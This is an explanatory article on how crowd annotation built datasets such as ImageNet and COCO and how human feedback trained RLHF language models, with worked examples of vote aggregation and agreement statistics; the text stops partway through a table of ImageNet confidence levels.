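# How paid image labelling and human feedback trained computer vision and RLHF language models

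## The basics of training on human judgement

Data annotation means attaching answers to examples so that a computer program can learn from them. Annotators, the people paid to do it, might name the animal in a photograph, write a good answer to a question, or read two replies from a chatbot and pick the better one. From about 2008, researchers bought such answers online in very large numbers. The first big use was computer vision, the branch of artificial intelligence that recognises what is in an image. Later, the same kind of paid work helped turn language models, which are programs that produce text, into assistants such as ChatGPT, through a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

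### Learning from a labelled photograph

Most computer vision systems of the 2010s were trained with supervised learning. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a textbook by Hardt and Recht (2021), describes the training data as pairs, each made up of an instance, such as a photograph, and a label, such as the word "dog". The learning is called "supervised" only because the data includes labels, not because anyone watches over the machine while it learns.

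A computer stores a photograph as a grid of numbers that record how bright each point, or pixel, is. A model is a calculation that turns those numbers into an answer. The calculation also uses other numbers, called parameters or weights, and training means changing them.

The Perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, is an early example of the whole procedure. It read images of 20 by 20 pixels through 400 light sensors and sorted them into two classes. It multiplied each pixel's value by a weight, added up the results, and chose one class if the total was positive and the other if it was negative. After every mistake, the machine corrected its weights.

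Suppose the photograph has only three pixels, with brightness 1, 0 and 2, and is labelled "dog". If the weights start at −1, 3 and 0, the total is −1, so the model's guess is "not a dog". Because this guess doesn't match the label, the correction adds each pixel's brightness to its weight. The weights become 0, 3 and 2, and the same photograph now gives a total of 4, so the guess is "dog". If the model had mistaken a cat for a dog, the correction would have subtracted each pixel's brightness from its weight instead.

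Hardt and Recht point out that correcting the answer for one photograph can spoil the answer for another, so it is not obvious that the corrections ever stop. Rosenblatt observed in experiments that they did. A theorem soon established that if any set of weights can sort all the images correctly, the Perceptron makes only a limited number of mistakes before it finds such a set.

Modern systems stack many such calculations in layers, an approach called deep learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of an image model whose first layers detect edges and simple shapes, while deeper layers combine these into faces or objects. These features emerge during training, without programmers writing them in, because the training algorithm adjusts weights throughout the network when the model makes mistakes. The corrections are smaller and subtler than Rosenblatt's, but the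 cycle of guess, comparison and adjustment is the same.

People have already labelled the training photographs, so the goal is generalisation, which means that the model's performance carries over to photographs it has never processed. A good model must also fit its training examples. Hardt and Recht note that a model which always gives the same answer generalises perfectly well but is almost always useless.

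This procedure does not check whether the label is correct. If an annotator labels a picture of a husky "wolf", the correction moves the weights towards "wolf" as much as it would if the label were right. Researchers call the labels that a dataset treats as correct "ground truth", even if some are wrong.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, needs almost no human labels. The usual task is to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an existing text, so the correct answer is already there. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay on how the field measures progress, says this objective "freed training data from human annotation". People still wrote the text, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions the data workers who collect, clean and filter it. But no one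 had to label each sentence, so the training data could grow to billions or trillions of examples.

Pretraining produces a base model, which makes a poor assistant because it has only been trained to continue text. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) prompts a strong base model, Llama 3.1 405B Base, with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

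Fine-tuning is further training of such a model on a smaller set of data chosen for a particular purpose. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images. To make an assistant, developers collect demonstrations, which are example answers written by people for the model to imitate. This is again supervised learning, with a request instead of a photograph and a whole written answer instead of a label. According to Lambert, this stage mainly teaches the format of an answer and the basic ability to follow instructions. Developers again use paid labour at this stage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the training that follows pretraining "highly labour-intensive", although algorithm-generated data are making it less so.

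In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a number, called the reward, instead of being given the right answer. Specialists call the model the policy because it is a rule for choosing what to do in a given situation. Training makes outputs with high rewards more probable and those with low rewards less probable. For example, if a policy writes four summaries of the same news story and one earns a much higher reward than the rest, the update makes the policy a little more likely to write summaries like that one. Over many rounds, it can learn to produce outputs that no person wrote for it to copy.

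The hard part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is defining the reward. A video game's score can serve as one, but no one knows how to write a formula that measures the quality of a summary or a piece of advice. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes RLHF as replacing hand-written reward functions with learned preferences. Annotators compare outputs, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices and issues the rewards. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) warns that comparisons are simple to ask for, but collecting good ones in large numbers can be slow and expensive. For some tasks, a program can determine the reward by checking the final answer to a mathematics problem or running a piece of code to see if it passes its tests. Developers call this a verifiable reward.

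### To imitate, to pursue, to measure

Human judgement therefore enters training in more than one way, and people arguing about how much AI "depends on human data" often don't distinguish between them. An annotator might, for example, work on the question of why the sky turns red at sunset.

The annotator can express a judgement as a written explanation, which the model trains to imitate. A photograph's label works the same way, but the answer is a single word. Imitation works well when people can produce the answer they want, but it limits the model to what annotators can write in the time they have.

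The annotator can also read two explanations that the model has produced and choose the better one. The choice helps set a reward that the model is then trained to increase. It is often easier to recognise a good explanation than to write one, and Lambert traces RLHF to problems like this, where people have preferences that they cannot fully put into words. In principle, the model may also learn to write better explanations than the annotator could, provided the annotator can tell that they are better. But this method introduces a new sort of error, because training steers the model towards any consistent mistake in the reward, whereas a bad demonstration is only one example among many.

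Annotators can also grade the explanations of a finished model, without the grades changing any of its parameters. These grades help developers decide which of two models to release and let researchers compare rival methods. The standard way to make such comparisons is a benchmark. *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reduces benchmarking to splitting the data into a training set and a test set, allowing any use of the training set, and ranking models on the test set. This relies on keeping the two sets separate. When models train on huge crawls of the web, outsiders cannot know whether the training data included the test questions, so a high score may partly reflect having trained on them.

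The same paid judgements can do two of these jobs at once. Researchers used the labels in ImageNet, the collection of photographs central to computer vision in the 2010s, both to train models and to score them. This saved money, but it hid any mistaken habit the annotators shared, because a model that learned the habit would score better for it.

### How Mechanical Turk worked

This work required people willing to answer small questions for money, and many researchers found them through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Amazon announced a test version of the website on 2 November 2005. The launch text, which Tilkov (2005) quoted in *Artificial Artifical Intelligence*, was aimed at programmers. A program could send a question and receive an answer as if it had called other software, but the question was answered by people who found it on the website and were paid for their answers. Amazon called this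 "artificial artificial intelligence".

The tasks included questions about images from the start. *Amazon's new Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Ryan, 2005), written the day after the announcement, gives the example of a task that asks whether a photograph shows a pizza parlour. Another task showed workers a business's name and address and asked them to pick the best picture of it from a set of street photographs. The requester wanted the answer itself, and it was a small step from there to training a vision model on thousands of such answers.

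A requester, Amazon's word for a company, organisation or person with work to offer, began by dividing the work into small, self-contained pieces called Human Intelligence Tasks, or HITs. Amazon gives the example of identifying the colour of the car in a photo, and explains that a project to categorise 10,000 images would become 10,000 HITs, which hundreds of people could work on at the same time. The requester set a price and a time limit for each HIT, such as the 10 cents and five minutes in Amazon's *HIT attributes*. The requester also decided how many workers should answer the same question, in order to compare their answers.

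Crowd workers, annotators who take small paid tasks from an open online marketplace, browsed the list of tasks and chose which to do. A requester could restrict a task to workers who reached a certain accuracy on a short qualification test. In *Making Better Use of the Crowd*, a survey for machine learning researchers, Vaughan (2018) mentions that requesters also commonly required workers to live in a particular country or to have an approval rate above some threshold, such as 97%, on earlier tasks.

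That approval rate gave requesters a good deal of power. Workers were paid only when the requester approved their submission, or when a set period ran out and the system approved it automatically. If the requester rejected the work, the worker lost the payment and had a worse record when applying for the next task. Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work* recommends rejection only where a worker has clearly made no effort, and calls it inappropriate to penalise people for mistakes that come from unclear instructions, but requesters still made the decision. The same page says that most workers "zealously guard their approval rating". Requesters could also pay a bonus for good work.

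Accounts were anonymous, and a requester saw a worker's identification code instead of a name. *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* (Snow, O'Connor and colleagues, 2008), one of the first careful studies of the marketplace as a source of training data, points out that a researcher who asked for ten answers to a question therefore got them from ten accounts, but not necessarily from ten people, because someone could break the rules and run several.

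Mechanical Turk attracted researchers because it was cheap and fast. Traditional annotation projects in language research relied on trained experts and were expensive. Snow and colleagues obtained 21,690 labels across five language tasks for $25.82, or about 840 labels per dollar, and one batch of 300 came back in under 11 minutes. These figures don't measure the quality of the labels, and the money researchers paid was also workers' income. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*, Kauffman (2026) describes coming to the site in 2015 after a serious illness and relying on it as a full-time job. At one time, more than 500,000 workers had signed up. Amazon shut the marketplace on 30 September 2026, according to its *Closure FAQs* (2026).

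Mechanical Turk was a poor fit for some kinds of human judgement, which AI developers could buy from data vendors instead. A data vendor recruits, instructs and pays annotators, often as contractors who stay with one project for some time, and sells their work to developers. On Mechanical Turk, a requester published a task and took whichever eligible strangers turned up. Some businesses fell in between. Vaughan lists CrowdFlower, a crowdsourcing platform with specialised services for companies, and Upwork, where clients hired freelancers for larger jobs such as writing an article. Judgements differ in how much they demand of annotators. One sentence of instructions is enough for labelling the colour of a car, but comparing two long answers to a medical question may take pages of guidelines and an annotator with medical training, which makes it unsuitable for a five-minute task paying 10 cents.

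From 2008 computer vision researchers paid crowd workers for image labels on a large scale. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used people's comparisons between short video clips to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. In 2022 assistants trained with RLHF reached the public, most visibly ChatGPT. From 2025 developers relied more and more on automatic rewards and on rubrics, which are lists of criteria that experts write for scoring an answer.

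## The image label and the building of ImageNet

Annotators gave computer vision researchers several kinds of label. A category label names something in the photograph, such as "dog". A bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle around all the visible parts of one object, so it records where the dog is. A segmentation mask follows the object's edge and marks which pixels belong to the dog.

More detailed labels take annotators much longer. Fei-Fei Li, in a 2010 set of slides titled *crowdsourcing, benchmarking & other cool things*, estimated that a person can judge whether a photograph shows a dog at a rate of two photographs a second. In *Crowdsourcing Annotations for Visual Object Detection* (2012), Su, Deng and Fei-Fei timed Mechanical Turk workers drawing boxes and found a median of 25.5 seconds, including a few seconds for the image to load. *Pointly-Supervised Instance Segmentation*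 (2021) gives an average of 79.2 seconds for an outline, enough time for more than 150 yes-or-no answers at Li's estimated rate. It also estimates that a box takes only 7 seconds with a newer technique, in which the annotator clicks on the object's outermost points. The 79.2- and 7-second figures exclude finding and naming the objects, which adds about 43 seconds per object.

### Students, volunteers and players

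When a dataset held only a few thousand photographs, researchers could label it themselves or ask people in the laboratory to do it. *Crowdsourcing in Computer Vision* (Kovashka, Russakovsky and colleagues, 2016) lists Caltech 101 and PASCAL VOC among the datasets that relied on such in-house annotators. Caltech 101 had 101 categories, commonly with 15 to 30 training photographs each. PASCAL VOC, the basis of a yearly competition that began in 2005, had only 20 categories but included boxes around objects and some outlines. By 2012 it had grown to 21,738 images. One person labelled all 12,000 images in another dataset, SUN09.

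Caltech 101 was limited in variety as well as size. *Dataset Issues in Object Recognition* points out that most of its photographs have little or no clutter, and that the object tends to be centred, in a stereotypical pose. A model could do well on such pictures and still fail on an ordinary snapshot of a kitchen.

Volunteers for LabelMe outlined objects in about 30,000 images. They chose which objects to outline and what to call them, so one person might write "car" where another wrote "taxi" or skipped the vehicle. According to Kovashka and colleagues, this lack of a standard caused problems for people training models on the data.

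The ESP game turned image labelling into entertainment. Two players looked at the same image, typed words separately, and tried to match as many words as possible before time ran out. A match was decent evidence that the word fitted the picture, because the players worked independently. Von Ahn and Dabbish estimated in *Labeling Images with a Computer Game* that if people played it as much as popular online games, they could label most images on the web in a few months. Players labelled millions of images, but *ImageNet*, the 2009 paper by Deng, Dong and colleagues that introduced the dataset of that name, identified two faults in the labels. People in a hurry type the obvious word, so the game collected "bird" far more often than "sparrow". The game also didn't record whether a player who typed a word such as "bank" meant a riverside or a financial institution. Most of the data was not public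 either.

Hays's computer vision lecture *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing* sorts these sources by what they offered annotators. LabelMe offered no incentive except perhaps altruism. The ESP game offered fun, though Hays questions whether it was fun enough, and Mechanical Turk offered money.

Sorokin and Forsyth (2008), in *Utility Data Annotation with Amazon Mechanical Turk*, paid $59 for 3,861 labels on 982 images. That is about 65 labels per dollar, or a cent and a half per label. Snow and colleagues got 840 labels per dollar for language tasks in the same year, presumably because answering a question about a sentence takes less time than marking up a picture. A fifth of Sorokin and Forsyth's workers produced 70% of the data, so the habits of a fairly small group affected the data much more than those of the many who tried a task or two and left.

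### From a dictionary to 14 million photographs

Li, Deng and colleagues at Princeton planned ImageNet on a larger scale than any earlier method could reach. They took their categories from WordNet, a database of English that groups words into sets of synonyms, or synsets, each with a single meaning. WordNet has about 80,000 noun synsets and arranges them from general to specific, so that a husky is a kind of working dog, which is a kind of dog, and so on up to mammal. Using WordNet dealt with both faults of the ESP game, because the two meanings of "bank" were separate categories from the start and the list included 147 categories of dog. They aimed for 500 to 1,000 photographs per synset, about 50 million in all.

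To find candidates, the team typed each synset's synonyms into several image search engines. Each engine returned at most a few hundred to a thousand pictures per query, so they needed more queries. WordNet's definition of "whippet" mentions dogs and greyhounds, so they also searched for "whippet dog" and "whippet greyhound". Then they translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian, so a search for German shepherds included "pastore tedesco". After removing duplicates, they had an average of more than 10,000 candidates per synset.

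Most of these candidate images were wrong. Deng and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 10% of image search results show what the user asked for. Li put the average for ImageNet's own mammal candidates at 26%, but the figure was 80% for the bottlenose dolphin, 4% for the walrus, and 1% for the fanaloka, a small carnivore from Madagascar.

So people had to look at every picture. The team first tried using undergraduates, and also considered letting algorithms do part of the work. In *Where have we been?*, a 2017 history of the project, Li and Deng explain that they kept people in charge because a machine-generated dataset can only match the best algorithms of its time. Researchers wanted the dataset so that they could develop algorithms good enough to sort the pictures themselves.

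Li worked out how long the looking would take. The plan at this point was to cover 40,000 synsets, half of WordNet's nouns, with 10,000 candidates each and three people to check every candidate:

40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 per second = 600,000,000 seconds, or about 19 years.

That is 19 years of nonstop work for one person, or 57 years at eight hours a day with no holidays. The assumed speed is also optimistic, since it allows little more than a glance at each picture, which may not be enough to tell a Burmese cat from a Siamese. Li concluded that "no graduate students would want to do this project!" But the work is easy to divide, because each picture can be labelled independently. With 1,000 people working at once, the 19 years would become a week.

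On Mechanical Turk, a worker saw a set of candidate pictures for one synset, with its definition and a link to Wikipedia, and clicked on those that contained the object. The instructions encouraged workers to accept a picture even if the object was partly hidden or the scene was cluttered, which made the collection somewhat less tidy than Caltech 101. Workers only had to confirm or reject a name that came from the search, which is quicker than labelling a picture from scratch.

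Accurate labelling depended on workers knowing what the category meant, and Li found that some of them did not read or understand the definition. WordNet includes some obscure meanings. One meaning of "keyboard" is a rack of hooks for hanging up keys, so a worker who skipped that definition would have approved hundreds of computer keyboards. The team added a quiz on the definition and a way for workers to report that a category was impossible to picture. Several workers voted on each image, and the harder categories needed more votes.

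ImageNet then grew quickly. By Li's count, it had no images in July 2008, 3 million that December and 11 million in April 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) gives the total in August 2014 as 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories. This was well short of the 50 million the team had hoped to reach within two years of the first paper, but ImageNet was larger and more varied than the other image classification datasets. Li and Deng count 49,000 workers from 167 countries.

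They date this work to 2007–2010, but Li's earlier slides date the team's discovery of crowdsourcing to "summer 2008" and give its image count that July as zero. The earlier account is probably right about the crowd work, since Li gave it within two years of the events and included month-by-month totals. The project itself may well have begun in 2007, with the undergraduates.

### Drawing and checking boxes

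Voting works for yes-or-no questions because each vote is cheap. Boxes take longer to draw, and two careful people rarely draw exactly the same one. Su and colleagues therefore had one worker draw each box and others check it, a version of a grading strategy that Sorokin and Forsyth had mentioned in general terms.

Suppose a photograph shows three raccoons. One worker draws a box around any one of them. A second worker checks that the box includes every visible part of the animal and is as tight as possible. If the box fails, the system discards it and requests a new one. If it passes, a third worker checks the whole photograph for raccoons without a box. The process repeats until every raccoon has one.

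New workers had to read the rules and pass a test before they could draw boxes. The test gave immediate feedback, for instance when a box around a young lion left out a paw. To catch checkers who approved everything without looking, the researchers mixed in gold-standard items, tasks with a trusted answer. They used boxes that several workers had agreed were good, and made bad ones by shifting those slightly. The system accepted a checker's batch only if the checker did well on the gold-standard items.

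Su and colleagues tried the routine on 2,000 ImageNet photographs from ten categories. Workers drew 6,861 boxes, and the checkers accepted 62.2% of them. Without the training stage they accepted 58.0%, so training helped only a little. The researchers then inspected the final results themselves and judged 99.2% of the boxes accurate. They found that 97.9% of the images had a box for every object. The objects that workers had missed were all difficult cases, such as very small or blurred ones. These are good results, although ten categories that include bears, beds and bottles are an easier test than the full list.

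The claim that the routine saved money is less certain. Drawing and both checks took an average of 88.0 seconds per box, against at least 116.9 seconds for a voting system with two drawings and one check for missing objects. But the 88.0 seconds include only one drawing per box, and checkers rejected more than a third of the drawings. Redrawing raises the average to roughly 130 seconds. A voting system would also have had to replace bad drawings, so the routine may still have been cheaper, but the published comparison doesn't show by how much.

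Su and colleagues reported using their system to collect bounding boxes for more than a million ImageNet images. The training set for the 2012 ImageNet competition included 593,173 boxes on about 524,000 photographs.

### Outlines for 2.5 million objects

The COCO dataset added outlines of objects to the labels. Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014), in *Microsoft COCO*, wanted everyday scenes containing many objects, and they found that searching for pairs such as "dog + car" returned messier and more natural photographs than searching for "dog". They chose 91 kinds of object that a four-year-old would recognise. The 328,000 photographs contain an average of 7.7 labelled objects each, compared with 3.0 in ImageNet's detection data. Microsoft paid for the crowd work, which again went through Mechanical Turk.

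Asking 91 questions about every photograph would have cost too much, so the researchers grouped the categories into 11 families. A worker who saw no animals could rule out cats, dogs and horses with one answer. If there were animals, the worker dragged an icon for each kind onto one example of it. Eight workers checked each photograph, and a category counted as present if any of them marked it, because later stages could remove false alarms but not recover objects that everyone had missed. This stage took about 20,000 hours of work.

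In the second stage, workers put a cross on each object, up to ten of each kind, again with eight workers per photograph. This took another 10,000 hours.

Workers then outlined the objects, which took more than 22 hours per thousand outlines. Most workers' first attempts were coarse, so Lin and colleagues required them to pass a training task for each category, and only about one in three did. One worker traced each object. Other workers then picked out the poor outlines from grids of 64, and their answers counted only if they spotted at least three of the four bad outlines that the researchers had planted in the grid.

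At 22 hours per thousand, 2.5 million objects take 55,000 hours, and the three stages together take about 85,000. Lin and colleagues give the total only as "over 70,000 worker hours". Even 70,000 hours is 35 years of full-time work at 2,000 hours a year.

At first, the extra detail brought no clear improvement. Lin and colleagues tested two versions of an older type of object detector, one trained on PASCAL VOC and the other on COCO, using a standard score out of 100. The PASCAL version scored 29.6 on PASCAL's photographs and 16.9 on COCO's. The COCO version did slightly better on COCO, with 19.1, but worse on PASCAL, with 26.8. They attributed the lower PASCAL score to difficult pictures, which can act as noise if the model is too simple to make use of them. They expected substantially better scores from more data and from newer methods that came out of the ImageNet competition.

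### AlexNet and the reuse of ImageNet

From 2010, ImageNet's creators ran a yearly contest using part of the collection, with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training photographs. In 2012, each team trained its program on these photographs and then ran it on 100,000 test photographs whose labels the organisers kept secret. The program could make five guesses per photograph, and the result counted as an error if none matched the label.

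Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won in 2012 with a neural network now known as AlexNet. Its official error rate was 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up, a University of Tokyo team called ISI (ImageNet, 2012). The winning entry used some extra ImageNet photographs, but a version trained only on the supplied ones still reached 16.4% and made almost 10,000 fewer mistakes than ISI's program on the same test. It was ahead in nearly all categories, according to a later analysis by ImageNet. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017) reports a similar error rate for the network, 17.0%, on the 2010 contest's data.

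Every team had the same labels, so better labels cannot explain this gap. ISI's program described each photograph with features researchers had designed by hand, such as the directions of edges in small patches, and learned only how to weigh them. AlexNet instead learned its features from the raw pixels. It had 60 million parameters and trained for about a week on two graphics processors, chips that do many simple calculations at once.

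The labels mattered because the network had 60 million parameters. A network that large can memorise a small training set and then fail on new photographs, and it would probably have done so with the 15 to 30 pictures per category typical of Caltech 101. ImageNet supplied at least 732 in every category. Even with that many, Krizhevsky and colleagues needed dropout to limit memorisation. Dropout switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training so that it cannot rely too heavily on any one of them. Other teams soon adopted deep networks, and Li and Deng show the best error rate falling from 28% in 2010 to 3% in 2016.

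Networks trained on ImageNet also proved useful for tasks unrelated to its categories. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 labelled X-rays, far too few to train a large network from scratch. A developer can take a network already trained on ImageNet and replace its last layer, which chooses among the 1,000 categories, with one that chooses between "fracture" and "no fracture". Training then continues on the X-rays. The earlier layers, which detect edges and simple shapes, need only modest changes.

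This is pretraining followed by fine-tuning, as with language models, except that ImageNet pretraining used labels that crowd workers were paid to make. A laboratory that could not afford a million labels could start from a network already trained on them. However, Li and Deng noted in 2017 that most researchers still pretrained on only about 1 million of ImageNet's images, which by their count numbered roughly 15 million.

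## Agreement between annotators as a substitute for truth

ImageNet's builders had no answer key for their millions of candidate photographs, so they accepted a label when enough crowd workers agreed on it. The makers of many other datasets did the same. This works well if annotators make mistakes independently, because the majority usually outvotes those who misread a picture, but much less well if most annotators misread it in the same way.

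### How much a majority vote helps

Majority voting takes the label that most annotators chose. Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, worked out how often it gives the right answer in a simple case, with two possible labels and an odd number of annotators who are each right with the same probability, p. Three annotators produce a correct majority if all of them are right or if exactly one is wrong:

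p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

If each is right 80% of the time, this comes to 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896. So three such annotators give a correct majority 89.6% of the time, and five give one 94.2% of the time. For any odd number n, the formula adds up every outcome in which the number of wrong votes, i, is a minority:

Σ C(n, i) pⁿ⁻ⁱ (1 − p)ⁱ, for i from 0 to (n − 1)/2

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to pick which i annotators are wrong.

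The benefit of extra votes depends on how accurate the annotators are. Three annotators who are each right 90% of the time already produce a correct majority 97.2% of the time, so there is little reason to pay for eleven. At 50% accuracy, extra votes add nothing. Below 50%, they make the majority less accurate than a single annotator. Three annotators who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 35.2% of the time.

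Extra votes also use up money that could buy labels for new photographs. A requester who can afford 3,000 labels might get three each for 1,000 photographs, or one each for 3,000. Sheng and colleagues simulated this kind of choice on 12 existing datasets by deliberately corrupting some labels. Repeated labelling improved the trained model in some cases but not all. It was most worthwhile when labels were noisy, or when obtaining a new example cost a lot compared with labelling it.

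The formula also assumes that an annotator is equally accurate on every picture. Suppose that four-fifths of the pictures are easy, and annotators are right about them 95% of the time. On the rest they are right only 20% of the time, perhaps because those pictures show an animal that most people take for another. Average accuracy is still 80%, but a majority of three votes gives the correct label only 81.5% of the time, and a majority of five 81.1%. Voting removes nearly all the errors on the easy pictures but adds errors on the hard ones. Hiring more people from the same crowd doesn't help with the hard pictures, because most of them will make the same mistake.

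### When the majority should lose

Annotators differ in skill too. Suppose one is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. A majority vote among the three is correct 79.2% of the time, so the requester would do better to use the first annotator alone.

A weighted vote does at least as well and keeps everyone's answers. If there are two equally common labels and errors are independent, the right weight for each vote is log(p/(1 − p)), where p/(1 − p) is the odds that the annotator is right. Those odds are 9 to 1 for the strong annotator and 1.5 to 1 for each weak one. Independent odds multiply, so two weak annotators who agree have combined odds of only 2.25 to 1. Logarithms turn this multiplication into addition, so the strong annotator's vote weighs 2.20 and the two weak votes together weigh 0.81. Six weak annotators would have to agree to outweigh the strong one.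 An annotator who guesses gets a weight of zero, and one who is usually wrong gets a negative weight, so their "yes" counts as evidence for "no".

To use these weights, the requester needs to know how accurate each annotator is. The requester can also estimate this from gold-standard items, the tasks with trusted answers that ImageNet's builders mixed in to catch careless checkers. Snow and colleagues used expert-labelled examples to work out how each crowd worker tended to err, and weighted the votes accordingly. Compared with simple voting, this raised accuracy by an average of 4.0 percentage points on one language task and 3.4 on another.

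Someone has to pay for the trusted answers to gold-standard items, and a short test using these items doesn't measure an annotator's accuracy very precisely. If an annotator gets 80 of 100 items right, their true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 72% to 88%. And if a trusted answer is wrong, annotators who answer correctly lose marks.

### The Dawid–Skene model

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate annotators' error rates without any trusted answers. Their annotators were doctors who had each taken the same patients' histories and had not always recorded the same thing. The difficulty is circular. If the true answers were available, it would be easy to count each doctor's errors, and if the error rates were available, it would be easy to weigh the answers. The method breaks the circle by starting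 with a guess and improving it:

1. Take the majority answer for each item as a first guess at the truth.
2. Compare each annotator's answers with that guess, to estimate how often the annotator gives each answer when the true label is, say, "dog".
3. Use those rates, and how common each label is, to recalculate the probability of every possible label for every item.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the numbers stop changing.

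Passonneau and Carpenter, in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, give an example of the third step in which the majority loses. Their two labels were meanings of a word, but the same numbers work for cats. Suppose 20% of the pictures show a Burmese cat. Annotator A answers "Burmese" for 75% of the real Burmese cats, but also for 40% of the other pictures. For annotator B the figures are 65% and 30%, and for annotator C they are 90% and 20%. On one picture, A and B answer "Burmese" and C answers "other". The calculation multiplies how common each label is by the chance of getting exactly these three answers:

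Burmese: 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975

Other: 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768

Rescaling the two numbers to add up to 1 gives an 11% chance that the cat is Burmese and an 89% chance that it isn't. The chance that it's Burmese is low because A and B use "Burmese" too freely, Burmese cats are rare in this collection, and C seldom misses one.

The model records each annotator's habits, so even a poor annotator's answers can be useful. If an annotator often answers "sparrow" when shown a finch, that answer still narrows down the possibilities. An annotator whose answers are unrelated to the picture has no effect on the result.

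The model still relies on independence, though in a weaker form. *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues, 2024), a review of methods for combining labels, describes the key assumption as conditional independence, which means that for any given true label, one annotator's mistake must not make another's more likely. If most annotators mistake the same sidewinder for a horned viper, the model starts with "horned viper" as its estimate, lowers its reliability scores for the few who labelled the image correctly, and then assigns the wrong label an even higher probability.

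### Agreement beyond chance

Many projects collect two or more answers for only a sample of the items, to measure inter-annotator agreement. If agreement is high enough, one annotator labels each of the remaining items. The raw percentage of matching answers can be misleading. Suppose two annotators look at 100 pictures and each reports a dog in five of them, but never in the same five. They agree on 90% of the pictures, but only on pictures where neither reported a dog.

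Chance-corrected measures allow for this. If A is the share of items on which annotators agree and C is the share on which they would agree by chance, the score is

(A − C) / (1 − C)

Perfect agreement scores 1 and chance agreement scores 0. In the dog example, two people answering at random, each saying "no dog" 95% of the time, would agree on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of the pictures. The actual agreement is slightly lower, so the score is slightly below zero. Cohen's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha, the two best-known versions, differ in how they calculate chance agreement (C).

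Passonneau and Carpenter argue that a high agreement score is neither necessary nor sufficient for good labels. Two people who make the same mistake still agree, so in a yes-or-no task, two annotators who always gave the wrong answer would score a perfect 1. Accurate annotators can also get a low score when one label is rare. If 5% of the pictures contain a dog, two annotators who are each right 90% of the time, with independent errors, score only about 0.25. Agreement scores are better at showing that instructions are confusing than at showing that labels are correct.

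### Crowds against experts

Snow and colleagues gave researchers good reason to trust a crowd. They checked the crowd's work against existing expert labels for all five of their language tasks, and collected ten answers per item to see how much each extra answer helped.

In the most detailed comparison, workers read news headlines and rated six emotions, plus how positive or negative each headline was overall. The 7,000 ratings cost $2. The researchers compared them with experts' ratings using correlation, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. A single worker was clearly worse than a single expert, but on average four workers' combined ratings were as good as one expert's. Two workers were enough for anger, while surprise needed nine, and for fear even ten fell just short. Matching an expert is sometimes a low standard, since one expert's anger ratings had a correlation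 of only 0.459 with the average of the other experts' ratings.

Another task asked annotators which of three meanings "president" had in each of 177 passages. The majority's answer differed from the expert label only once, by nine votes to one. The majority was right, because the expert label had wrongly classified a mention of the president of Egypt as meaning the head of a company.

Fort, Adda and Cohen (2011), in *Amazon Mechanical Turk*, reviewed studies of language tasks harder than choosing among three meanings and found several in which crowd workers did badly. In one study, workers sorted businesses into types such as car dealers and health services, and a standard machine learning program did better than they did.

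*Anveshan* (Bhardwaj, Passonneau and colleagues, 2010) studied how well annotators agreed when labelling the meanings of words that had 9.5 meanings on average. Among five or six trained annotators, chance-corrected agreement was 0.67 for the adjective "long", 0.54 for "fair" and 0.49 for "quiet". Among 14 or 15 crowd workers, it was 0.15 for "long", 0.25 for "fair" and 0.08 for "quiet", the last of which is close to random answering. The researchers concluded that a few trained people were better for this task than a larger number of untrained ones.

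Passonneau later changed the method and got a better result from the crowd. She and Carpenter collected up to 25 labels per sentence for 45 words, admitted only workers with a long record of approved work, and combined the answers with the Dawid–Skene model. For 42 of the words, the model gave at least four-fifths of its labels a probability above 99%. Each finished label cost $0.33, compared with $0.70 for labels from trained students. But the probabilities are the model's own estimates and depend on its assumption that workers make errors independently. The study had no outside source of truth to settle disagreements between the crowd and the students.

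*Non-Expert Evaluation of Summarization Systems is Risky* (Gillick and Liu, 2010) describes a different failure. Gillick and Liu asked crowd workers to score news summaries produced by eight computer programs, and compared the scores with those of expert judges. One program copied the opening sentences of the latest article. The experts ranked it sixth for overall quality, but the workers ranked it first, apparently because copied sentences read smoothly. The comparison is not entirely fair to the workers, since only two of them scored each summary, and they judged it against two model summaries without seeing the original articles. The experts were also inconsistent, giving two identical summaries the same score only a little more than half the time. But Gillick and Liu doubted that more votes would have produced the experts' ranking, and they were probably right if the workers shared a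 preference for smooth writing. The same kind of preference also matters when annotators choose between chatbot answers.

### "Cat" and "Burmese cat"

To decide how many votes each category needed, ImageNet's builders had at least ten workers vote on each picture in a first sample. Deng and colleagues used these votes to draw up a table of how likely a picture was to be correct after any given set of answers. They then collected votes on every remaining picture until it reached a fixed level of confidence. Their published example covers two categories:

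| "Yes" votes | "No" votes | Confidence for "cat" | Confidence for "Burmese cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 85% | 69% |
| 2 | 0 | 97% | 83% |
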